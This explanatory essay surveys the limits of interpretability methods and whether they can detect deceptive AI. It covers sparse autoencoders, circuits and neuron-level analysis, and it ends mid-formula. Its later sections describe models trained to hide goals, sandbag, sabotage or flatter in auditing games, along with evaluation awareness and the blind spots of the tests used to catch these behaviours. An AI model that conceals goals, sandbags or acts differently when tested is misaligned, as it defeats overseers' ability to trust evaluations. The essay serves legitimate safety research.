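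Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activity and rewarding descriptions that help it remove the noise. The share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little change in how informative the descriptions were. However, all these figures measure agreement with the text, so a true claim about what the model is planning could still count as unsupported. A claim that matches the text may also add nothing that an auditor could not have read there.

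This second possibility undermines many of the usual tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research showing that existing benchmarks for these methods can be solved from the transcript alone, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. It argues that looking inside a model can reveal more than reading the transcript only when the transcript lacks the knowledge in question, such as a secret the model learned in training. The hidden Oxford study was a secret of this kind. But the verbaliser in that audit began as a copy of the target model, so it may have named the study partly from its own memory. Its answer would still have helped the auditors, since the copy inherited its memory from the target, but it would be weaker evidence that the verbaliser can read the target's activity.

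Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a network cannot be put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. They had not found this to be an obstacle in their audits, but in those audits they looked for things people already have words for.

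## Do interpretability methods describe what a network really computes?

Researchers who break a network into features and circuits don't depend on a verbaliser's wording, but they still have to label what they find, and a plausible label can be wrong.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. People would probably add the numbers and carry. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Both methods give the same answers, so researchers could not have told them apart by testing the outputs.

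An explanation of a network may have to be faithful, complete and unique. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and a researcher concludes that the network approves everyone who earns more than £30,000. The explanation is faithful if the network does compare income with that figure. It is complete if nothing else, such as the applicant's postcode, ever changes the decision. It is unique if no other explanation fits the evidence equally well. A rule about tax paid might, because tax rises with income. A partial explanation may be enough to repair a known fault, but ruling out a hidden rule requires a complete one.

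In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose five tests for a good explanation:

| Test | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether changing a part of the network affects the output as much as the method predicts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased input |
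| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model |

Even an explanation that passes all five may not be unique, because several explanations could fit and a stable method could return the same one every time. Critics also complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples and leave out the cases where a method failed.

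### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For this reason, Anthropic (2023) gave up on the obvious approach of taking a network apart neuron by neuron.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A layer with d neurons has only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly so. With 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction with only a little interference between concepts. Each neuron would then contribute to many concepts, which would make it hard to interpret on its own.

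An extreme case has two neurons and three concepts:

storm = (1, 0), boat = (−0.5, 0.87), invoice = (−0.5, −0.87).

To measure a concept's strength, the network multiplies the activity by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only "storm" is present, the readings are 1 for "storm" and −0.5 for the other two, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If "storm" and "boat" are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each concept's reading is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

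A sparse autoencoder relies on the same condition. Each of its features is a direction, and the features together form its dictionary. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every concept, and sparse autoencoders can find readable features where there is no superposition.

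### What the training objective rewards

A sparse autoencoder is trained with two penalties, one for reconstructing its input poorly and one for activating features. Together, these penalties can favour a wrong description even in very simple cases.

Suppose the activity contains one concept at strength 1, and the autoencoder has a feature that points in exactly the right direction. Training chooses the feature's strength, f, to minimise

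(1 − f)² + λf.

If λ, the weight on active features, is 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9, where it is 0.19. At the correct answer, f = 1, the loss is 0.20. The autoencoder therefore represents the concept as weaker than it is. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising strength.

A more serious error is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word responds instead. The training objective can explain this, because it penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose "short" activates two concepts at strength 1, "starts with S" and the word itself, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate features have a total strength of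 2, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the activity just as well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it. Limiting the number of active features doesn't solve this, since the combined feature counts as one instead of two.

An auditor who relied on the "starts with S" feature would miss "short" without any warning. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for words where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. But they must know which concept to check, and sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove that requirement.

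Features also split as the autoencoder gets larger. One that responds to "bank" may become two, for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement. But a feature may also break up into ones that merely detect particular words. The number of concepts found therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features never or almost never respond.

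### Activity that the features leave out

To measure how much a sparse autoencoder misses, researchers often put its copy back into the model and see how well the model still predicts text. They compare the resulting loss with the original loss and with the loss after removing the activity altogether:

share recovered = (loss after removal − loss with copy) / (loss after removal − original loss).

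Suppose these losses are 10, 2.0 and 1.5. The share recovered is then 8/8.5, or 94%. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) argued that a model can score this high and still lose much of its ability, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which may do more damage.

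Neel Nanda thought this was probably true, but replied that the estimate is rough because the right conversion from loss to computing power is hard to find. Newer designs make better copies, but Barez and colleagues report that better copies do not reliably make the features more useful in later tasks.

### Is there one right dictionary?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, and broad groups of related features are more consistent than individual ones. Rare features vary most, which is a problem for safety because the dangerous computations an auditor most wants to find may also be rare. Combining many training runs would help, but it takes more computation.

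Some of this variation comes from imperfect training, but there may also be no single right answer. Classical results guarantee that a dictionary can be recovered if its directions overlap only slightly. When they overlap more, different combinations of features can produce the same activity. Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models.

Bushnaq went further and argued that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activity at all. Suppose a model represents "elephant" as the sum of "large", "grey" and "has a trunk", and some circuits read the whole sum while others read the parts. Both descriptions are accurate, but a dictionary that used both at once would count the same activity twice.

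Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on language models that have random weights and have learned nothing. These autoencoders also produce features that look interpretable, and the usual overall scores often fail to distinguish them from the features of trained models. The features may come from the text itself, which contains many concepts that occur a few at a time, because a random network may largely preserve that structure. Random layers may also create or amplify such structure. A feature that responds only to legal documents may therefore reflect something about legal documents and nothing about what the model learned to do with them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a high average score doesn't show which ones. Researchers need to run the same method on an untrained network for comparison.

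### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Interventions provide better evidence than labels. If a model reads the sequence A B C A B, it should predict C. Small networks often do this with two attention heads, parts that move information between positions in the text. The first head records at each position which token came before it. The second finds a position whose record matches the current token, B, and copies the token there, C. When researchers disabled heads of the second kind, small models became worse at learning from context. In larger models the behaviour involves more parts, spread over several layers.

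Researchers call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when they replace activity in the rest of the network with activity from an altered input. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

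Even a perfect score on sufficiency may not identify a unique circuit. Suppose a network has three routes to the same answer, each of which works alone. Removing one route doesn't change the answer, so none of them is necessary. Any one route or combination of routes is sufficient, so seven circuits pass the test, and the three smallest are the same size. A method that removes connections one at a time will find one of these three, depending on where it starts. The result is faithful, since the network does use that route, but it is neither complete nor unique.

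Real networks have redundant routes, and some parts compensate when researchers disable others. Testing parts in combination can reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with every part added, so 30 parts have more than a billion.

### Tracing computations in a replacement model

Anthropic (2025) described a way to connect features into circuits. The researchers build a replacement model in which a component that is easier to interpret replaces the original's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. This component, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs instead of copying one layer's activity. For a given prompt, researchers can then graph which features activated which others to produce the next word. They can check the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as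 predicted.

On a single prompt, the replacement can match the original's activity exactly because the researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add a correction for the error at each layer. The match is therefore little evidence of the features' quality. When the transcoder's output fully replaced that of the original layers in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched on only about half of the prompts. The match tends to be better for recalling facts than for arithmetic or complex reasoning. The graph also takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

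Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that some of what researchers see may come from the tools rather than the model. People needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. A full set for the open model Gemma 2 9B took about 3,800 hours on H100 chips, and the number of transcoder weights grows roughly with the square of the model's depth.

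Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath write that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method. They compare the method to biology, which also studies mechanisms that nobody designed. Biologists learn a lot from partial explanations, and an incomplete graph can correctly show a step that matters. But an auditor can't conclude from such a graph that a model has no other reason for its answer.

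### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an early attempt that changed how neurons in a layer compete with one another. With this change, a person could quickly find a clear interpretation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have hidden other features, because weakly active neurons still carried mixed signals that a later step in the network could amplify.

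A stricter method forces most of a network's weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, fewer than 1% of the weights remain, each neuron receives input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks are small. Researchers tested these circuits by intervention and found them necessary and sufficient for their tasks, which is rarely possible in ordinary networks. However, at a given size, sparser networks perform worse. They also take much more computing power to train, and it is hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger sparse networks offer a better balance of ability and readability than smaller ones, so making a network readable may reduce its ability less at larger scales.

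Other researchers retrain an existing language model together with a sparse autoencoder whose features must be at right angles to each other. Each pattern of activity then has only one description in those features. The method makes the description unique by changing the model, so it doesn't show what the original model was computing. Like weight-sparse training, it helps with safety only if developers are willing to deploy the altered model.

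### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were mistaken to abandon neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found one of the best-known examples of superposition, a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in an arbitrary combination of neurons that later neurons would decode. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

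Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. In the smaller networks, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts together.

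Cammarata studied the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative halves of a neuron's activity separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had given the median neuron of a small model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

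The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched it develop might miss the connection and call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for weak activity and with how broadly one defines a concept, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

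In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) relied less on judging what makes a neuron respond and looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output.

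A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact. These results weaken the case that neurons are unreadable. Auditors still need to study circuits, though, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain why it did so on a particular occasion.

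*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that explanations using neurons can be as sparse as those using sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Working with neurons also avoids the errors that come from training a second network to copy the first.

### How much do the neuron descriptions cover?

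Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested completeness more directly. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activity token by token. Replacing the neuron with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

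The descriptions capture much of what the neurons do, but they leave out a substantial part of even their strong activity. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A small rise in average loss is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a computation matters on only one prompt in a million, removing it will hardly change the average loss. Bushnaq had made a similar point about testing sparse autoencoders, arguing that destroying 95% of the circuits in a very capable model might make little difference to its predictions, because the other 5% could handle most of the common cases.

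The small share of neurons needed may also make larger models look easier to interpret than they are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose about twentyfold, so a person tracing the computation would have far more to read. AI agents could do much of that reading, though people would then have to trust or check the agents' descriptions.

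Older networks may be less readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. This fits Cammarata's view that network design makes a large difference, but it also means that results from one design may not hold for another. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the neuron methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

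The neuron findings also don't cover attention. According to Sharkey and colleagues, single attention heads can be polysemantic too, and their attention patterns can mislead researchers. A readable neuron also isn't necessarily the best detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

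By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding models by taking them apart. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they do not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, since more of a model's thinking now happens outside its written reasoning and recent incidents need explaining.

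## Can interpretability show that a model is not deceptive?

Researchers who have given up on fully explaining a network may still hope to detect deception in it. Detecting deception is the strongest use claimed for interpretability, because a deceptive model's outputs are aimed at passing behavioural tests.

### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compared testing a model's behaviour for deceit to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote the 2018 papers on amplification and debate, wanted developers to be able to scan a finished model much as doctors scan a patient. The scan would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, among many other faults. Developers would then treat the model and scan it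 again.

Amodei also hoped that interpretability would settle the argument over whether models are likely to deceive people or seek power. Researchers had made models deceive people in somewhat artificial experiments, but had no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use. Amodei attributed this lack of evidence to their inability to catch a model while it was thinking deceitfully. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found convincing and others laughable. One researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI was sceptical that evidence from inside a model would persuade other people either.

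Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. But he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, its researchers had found about 3% of the model's concepts, or less.

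### Why Nanda stopped expecting high reliability

Neel Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor black-box methods would make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable without a major change in how people do the research. By highly reliable, he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to achieve this. He first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei, but later corrected this because Amodei had not quite claimed that interpretability was the only path.

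The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To certify that a model is not deceptive, auditors must know that they would have found deception if it were there.
2. Their tools make mistakes and leave parts of the network unexplained.
3. Nobody knows independently what a large network computes, so nobody can measure how often the tools are wrong.
4. So when auditors find no deception, they can't tell whether the model is honest or they missed something.

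The flaws of sparse autoencoders support the second step. Nanda added that models seem to combine tidy structure with a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that an important ability like deception would be in the tidy part, but could not be sure. Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. Applying the methods to the newest models would probably require a lot of work by other AI systems, which would add their own errors.

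On the third step, Nanda pointed out that researchers have to judge their explanations by proxies for the truth about what the model is doing, such as how well a copy of the activity preserves the model's predictions. On the fourth, he remained fairly hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, since researchers can test a suspicious circuit. But a failed search reveals little unless they know how much of the model they have to understand, and he asked whether that was 90%, 99% or 99.99%. In his earlier list of uses for interpretability, he had called detecting deception a much lower bar than a full audit. That may be true of finding deception, but ruling it out seems to require most of a full audit.

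A reader suggested getting around the fourth step by running only the part of a model that researchers understand, if that were 99.9% of it, and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle, but replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Goodfire's neuron descriptions have since reached 73% on one measure, still far below 99.9%. Nanda said he might agree if researchers adopted a stricter standard for understanding a model. But he doubted that the idea was practical, and worried that many pieces that each made sense could still combine into something dangerous.

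His conclusion is a forecast about research, and he held it with limited confidence. He did not feel able to predict what very large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he was more hopeful about systems that come before superintelligence. But he thought enthusiasts applied a double standard by rejecting behavioural tests for lacking a certainty that interpretability also lacks. Barez and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the field, also think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

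### What a good test would tell a developer

Even a test much better than today's can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a test catches 99% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If developers test 100,000 models, they can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
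| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged models, or about 9%, are deceptive. A developer who discards every flagged model will throw away about ten honest models for each deceptive one, and will be under commercial pressure to explain the flags away. A flag is stronger evidence of deception when deception is more common. If 1 model in 10 were deceptive, about 92% of the flagged models would be deceptive.

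In the same table, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000. That is very reassuring, and seems to count against Nanda, but it depends almost entirely on the test catching 99% of deceptive models. If the test catches only half of them, a pass lowers the chance to just 1 in 2,000 or so.

Developers can estimate how often a test catches deceptive models only by trying it on models they know to be deceptive, which in practice they have to make themselves. The test would have to catch all of 299 such models to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, and all of 2,995 to give the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1%. The result would still apply only to deceptive models like the ones in the sample, and a new model may be different. When a reader mentioned a deception probe with a reported accuracy of 95–99%, Nanda replied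 that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

### Several tests with the same blind spot

Developers can reduce false alarms by testing flagged models again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about 91% of the models that fail both will be deceptive. If three tests each miss 10% of deceptive models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of deceptive models would pass all three.

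However, the tests may fail on the same models. Let b be the share of deceptive models that none of the tests can detect, and let m be each test's chance of missing any other deceptive model. If those other misses are independent, the chance that n tests all miss is

b + (1 − b)mⁿ.

Suppose each test still misses 10% of deceptive models, but half of those misses come from a shared blind spot, so that b is 5% and m is about 5.3%. Three tests together then miss about 5% of deceptive models, roughly fifty times as many as before, and adding seven more tests barely lowers that figure. A shared blind spot is quite likely if researchers developed all the tests on the same few planted goals, or if every test looks for concepts that people already have names for.

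Nanda himself gives the main reply to his argument, which is that a check that misses many deceptive models can still be worth having as one safeguard among several. If behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check catches 40% of those, the two together miss 6%. The internal check's value depends on how many deceptive models it catches that the other tests miss, so a more accurate check that fails on the same models as the other tests could add less.

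Nanda would monitor a model in use with probes that take little compute, and run slower checks when the probes flag something. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a "big convert to probes" and said that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He also wanted to use interpretability to investigate strange incidents, where it might help researchers find explanations nobody had considered, which they could then test in other ways. A wrong answer does less harm in these uses than when developers treat a scan that finds nothing wrong as proof of safety.

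Another reader thought that developers would not need a full search. On this view, a capable model that is nearly aligned will either pretend to be aligned or help its developers align its successor. Developers then only need to use interpretability to tell whether deception is common and growing or rare and shrinking. That is easier, but the answer would be misleading if the tools missed a larger share of deception in each new generation.

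### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

Some critics go further than Nanda and argue that the search for deception is hopeless in principle. Cryptography suggests that a network could contain harmful behaviour that no feasible inspection would reveal. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to a long critique by Charbel-Raphaël, grants that an AI limited to the resources of our universe might be unable to find deception in the weights of a network even as small as GPT-3.

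But the result is about networks that could exist, and developers need to examine the ones that training produces. The reply argues that the algorithms training can learn are a special class, unlikely to be anywhere near as hard to read as the worst case. Similarly, no method can prove what every possible program will do, but engineers prove useful facts about many of the programs people write. The post also says that almost all safety experts would expect that a friendly, much more capable AI with access to the training process could guarantee that a smaller model was safe.

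A second general objection is that listing everything a network does would take too much work. According to the post, such a list is probably neither feasible nor desirable, but it may also be unnecessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of each crystal in the steel, because these small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities, such as strain and heat. Deception may also be a large-scale behaviour in a network. If only a few behaviours at that level are active for each word a model produces, checking all of them could take little work.

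The post gives each of these plausible stories at most an even chance of being right. They are enough to answer the claim that interpretability cannot work in any realistic case. But they don't supply a test, and they are less convincing for a model deliberately built to deceive, since it need not resemble what ordinary training produces. The post is most sympathetic to the objection that strange and powerful AI may well arrive before the interpretability tools are ready.

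### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers can check how well audits work by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade AI answers, and to hide this aim. Three teams found the aim. Amodei reported that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The model has since become a common test case. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version that anyone can study.

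People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore had an AI agent play the same game many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and the search through training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

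In both versions of the game, the model had a hidden goal and auditors succeeded by finding it, so we learn little about whether auditors can clear an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made this part of the task. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one evaluation. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might cause false alarms.

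A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model, be no more than 50% suspicious of each innocent one, and give clear evidence for its accusations. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right.

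The probes were more informative than the transcripts and prompts, and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many evaluations. But they also flagged models that were not sandbagging, and the team found their readings hard to calibrate and therefore hard to trust. Training was the most useful method. A single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

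Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and a handful of models cannot provide a reliable error rate. Their red team also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier or harder to detect. Even so, the result illustrates the problem with false alarms. The auditors wrongly flagged more models than they correctly flagged, even though two in five were sandbagging, a far more favourable ratio for detection than 1 deceptive model in 1,000.

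A later exercise went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. One researcher then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

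This was a test of behavioural auditing, and the developers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. Yet the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and scores. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging across thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured the evidence. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the worst transcripts himself.

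### When good evidence does not help the auditor

The largest comparison of auditing tools found a similar gap between having evidence and using it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, using four combinations of training methods per behaviour. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and the models were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

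Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best set of tools, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate on the easiest group of targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on targets with the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group of targets, the investigator's average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%.

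Evidence from a sparse autoencoder helped an investigator identify one model's behaviour but not another's. The first model was sceptical of laws on AI. In one version of that model, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. When the autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. The second model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

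Pushing a model's activity towards honesty also produced false leads. The model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on them, which lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. A better investigator might ignore such confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and they write that the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable.

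AuditBench does not measure false accusations, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator could guess ten times. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to see inside a model, since narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of it. On the other hand, behavioural tools may look better in these games than they would on a commercial model. Companies put much more effort into making a commercial model say agreeable things, so its words may reveal less about its underlying tendencies.

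### Internal checks before release

Anthropic already examines its models' internal representations before releasing them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of its methods for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, lists sparse autoencoder features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic's researchers could use these features to see which concepts were active when the model misbehaved and to estimate which ones influenced its behavior.

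*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published account of its tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence connected this awareness to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, which are all earlier models.

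These scores don't measure deception, because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and still act exactly as it would in real use, which is what Anthropic asks of it. But they weaken the evidence from the behavioural audits, because good conduct in a test is less reassuring if it depended on the model knowing it was being tested. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

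Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely with four partial arguments, rather than relying on an interpretability scan that finds no deception. The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, details of how the company trained its current models, and alignment tests. Nanda recommended this kind of portfolio, but its parts could share blind spots. Earlier models may have looked safe partly because they passed similar tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

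In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

Nanda had suggested an experiment that would address part of cheema's complaint. Researchers could alter a model's internal activity so that it no longer believes it is being tested, then see whether it behaves worse. If it does, they have strong evidence that its good conduct depended on that belief. If it behaves just as well, the result is encouraging, but they still have to show that they removed the belief itself and not just the signs of it that their tools can detect.

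## If we could see a dangerous goal in a model, could we remove it?

Suppose the doubts about detection are wrong, and developers can reliably read a model's goals. Before releasing a new model, they find that it intends to act against them as soon as it can. Yudkowsky objects that they still wouldn't know how to fix it.

### A diagnosis without a cure

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, a few of which concern interpretability. He imagined developers using interpretability to discover that a system still too weak to be very dangerous is planning to kill people. They can refuse to run it, but they have not learned how to build a stronger system without such plans, and a competitor may build a dangerous one a couple of years later.

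Olah's plan for auditing includes a partial answer, which is to discard the bad model and train another. How well this works depends on how often training goes wrong. If a share q of training runs produce a dangerous model, and the audit never makes a mistake, developers need on average

1/(1 − q)

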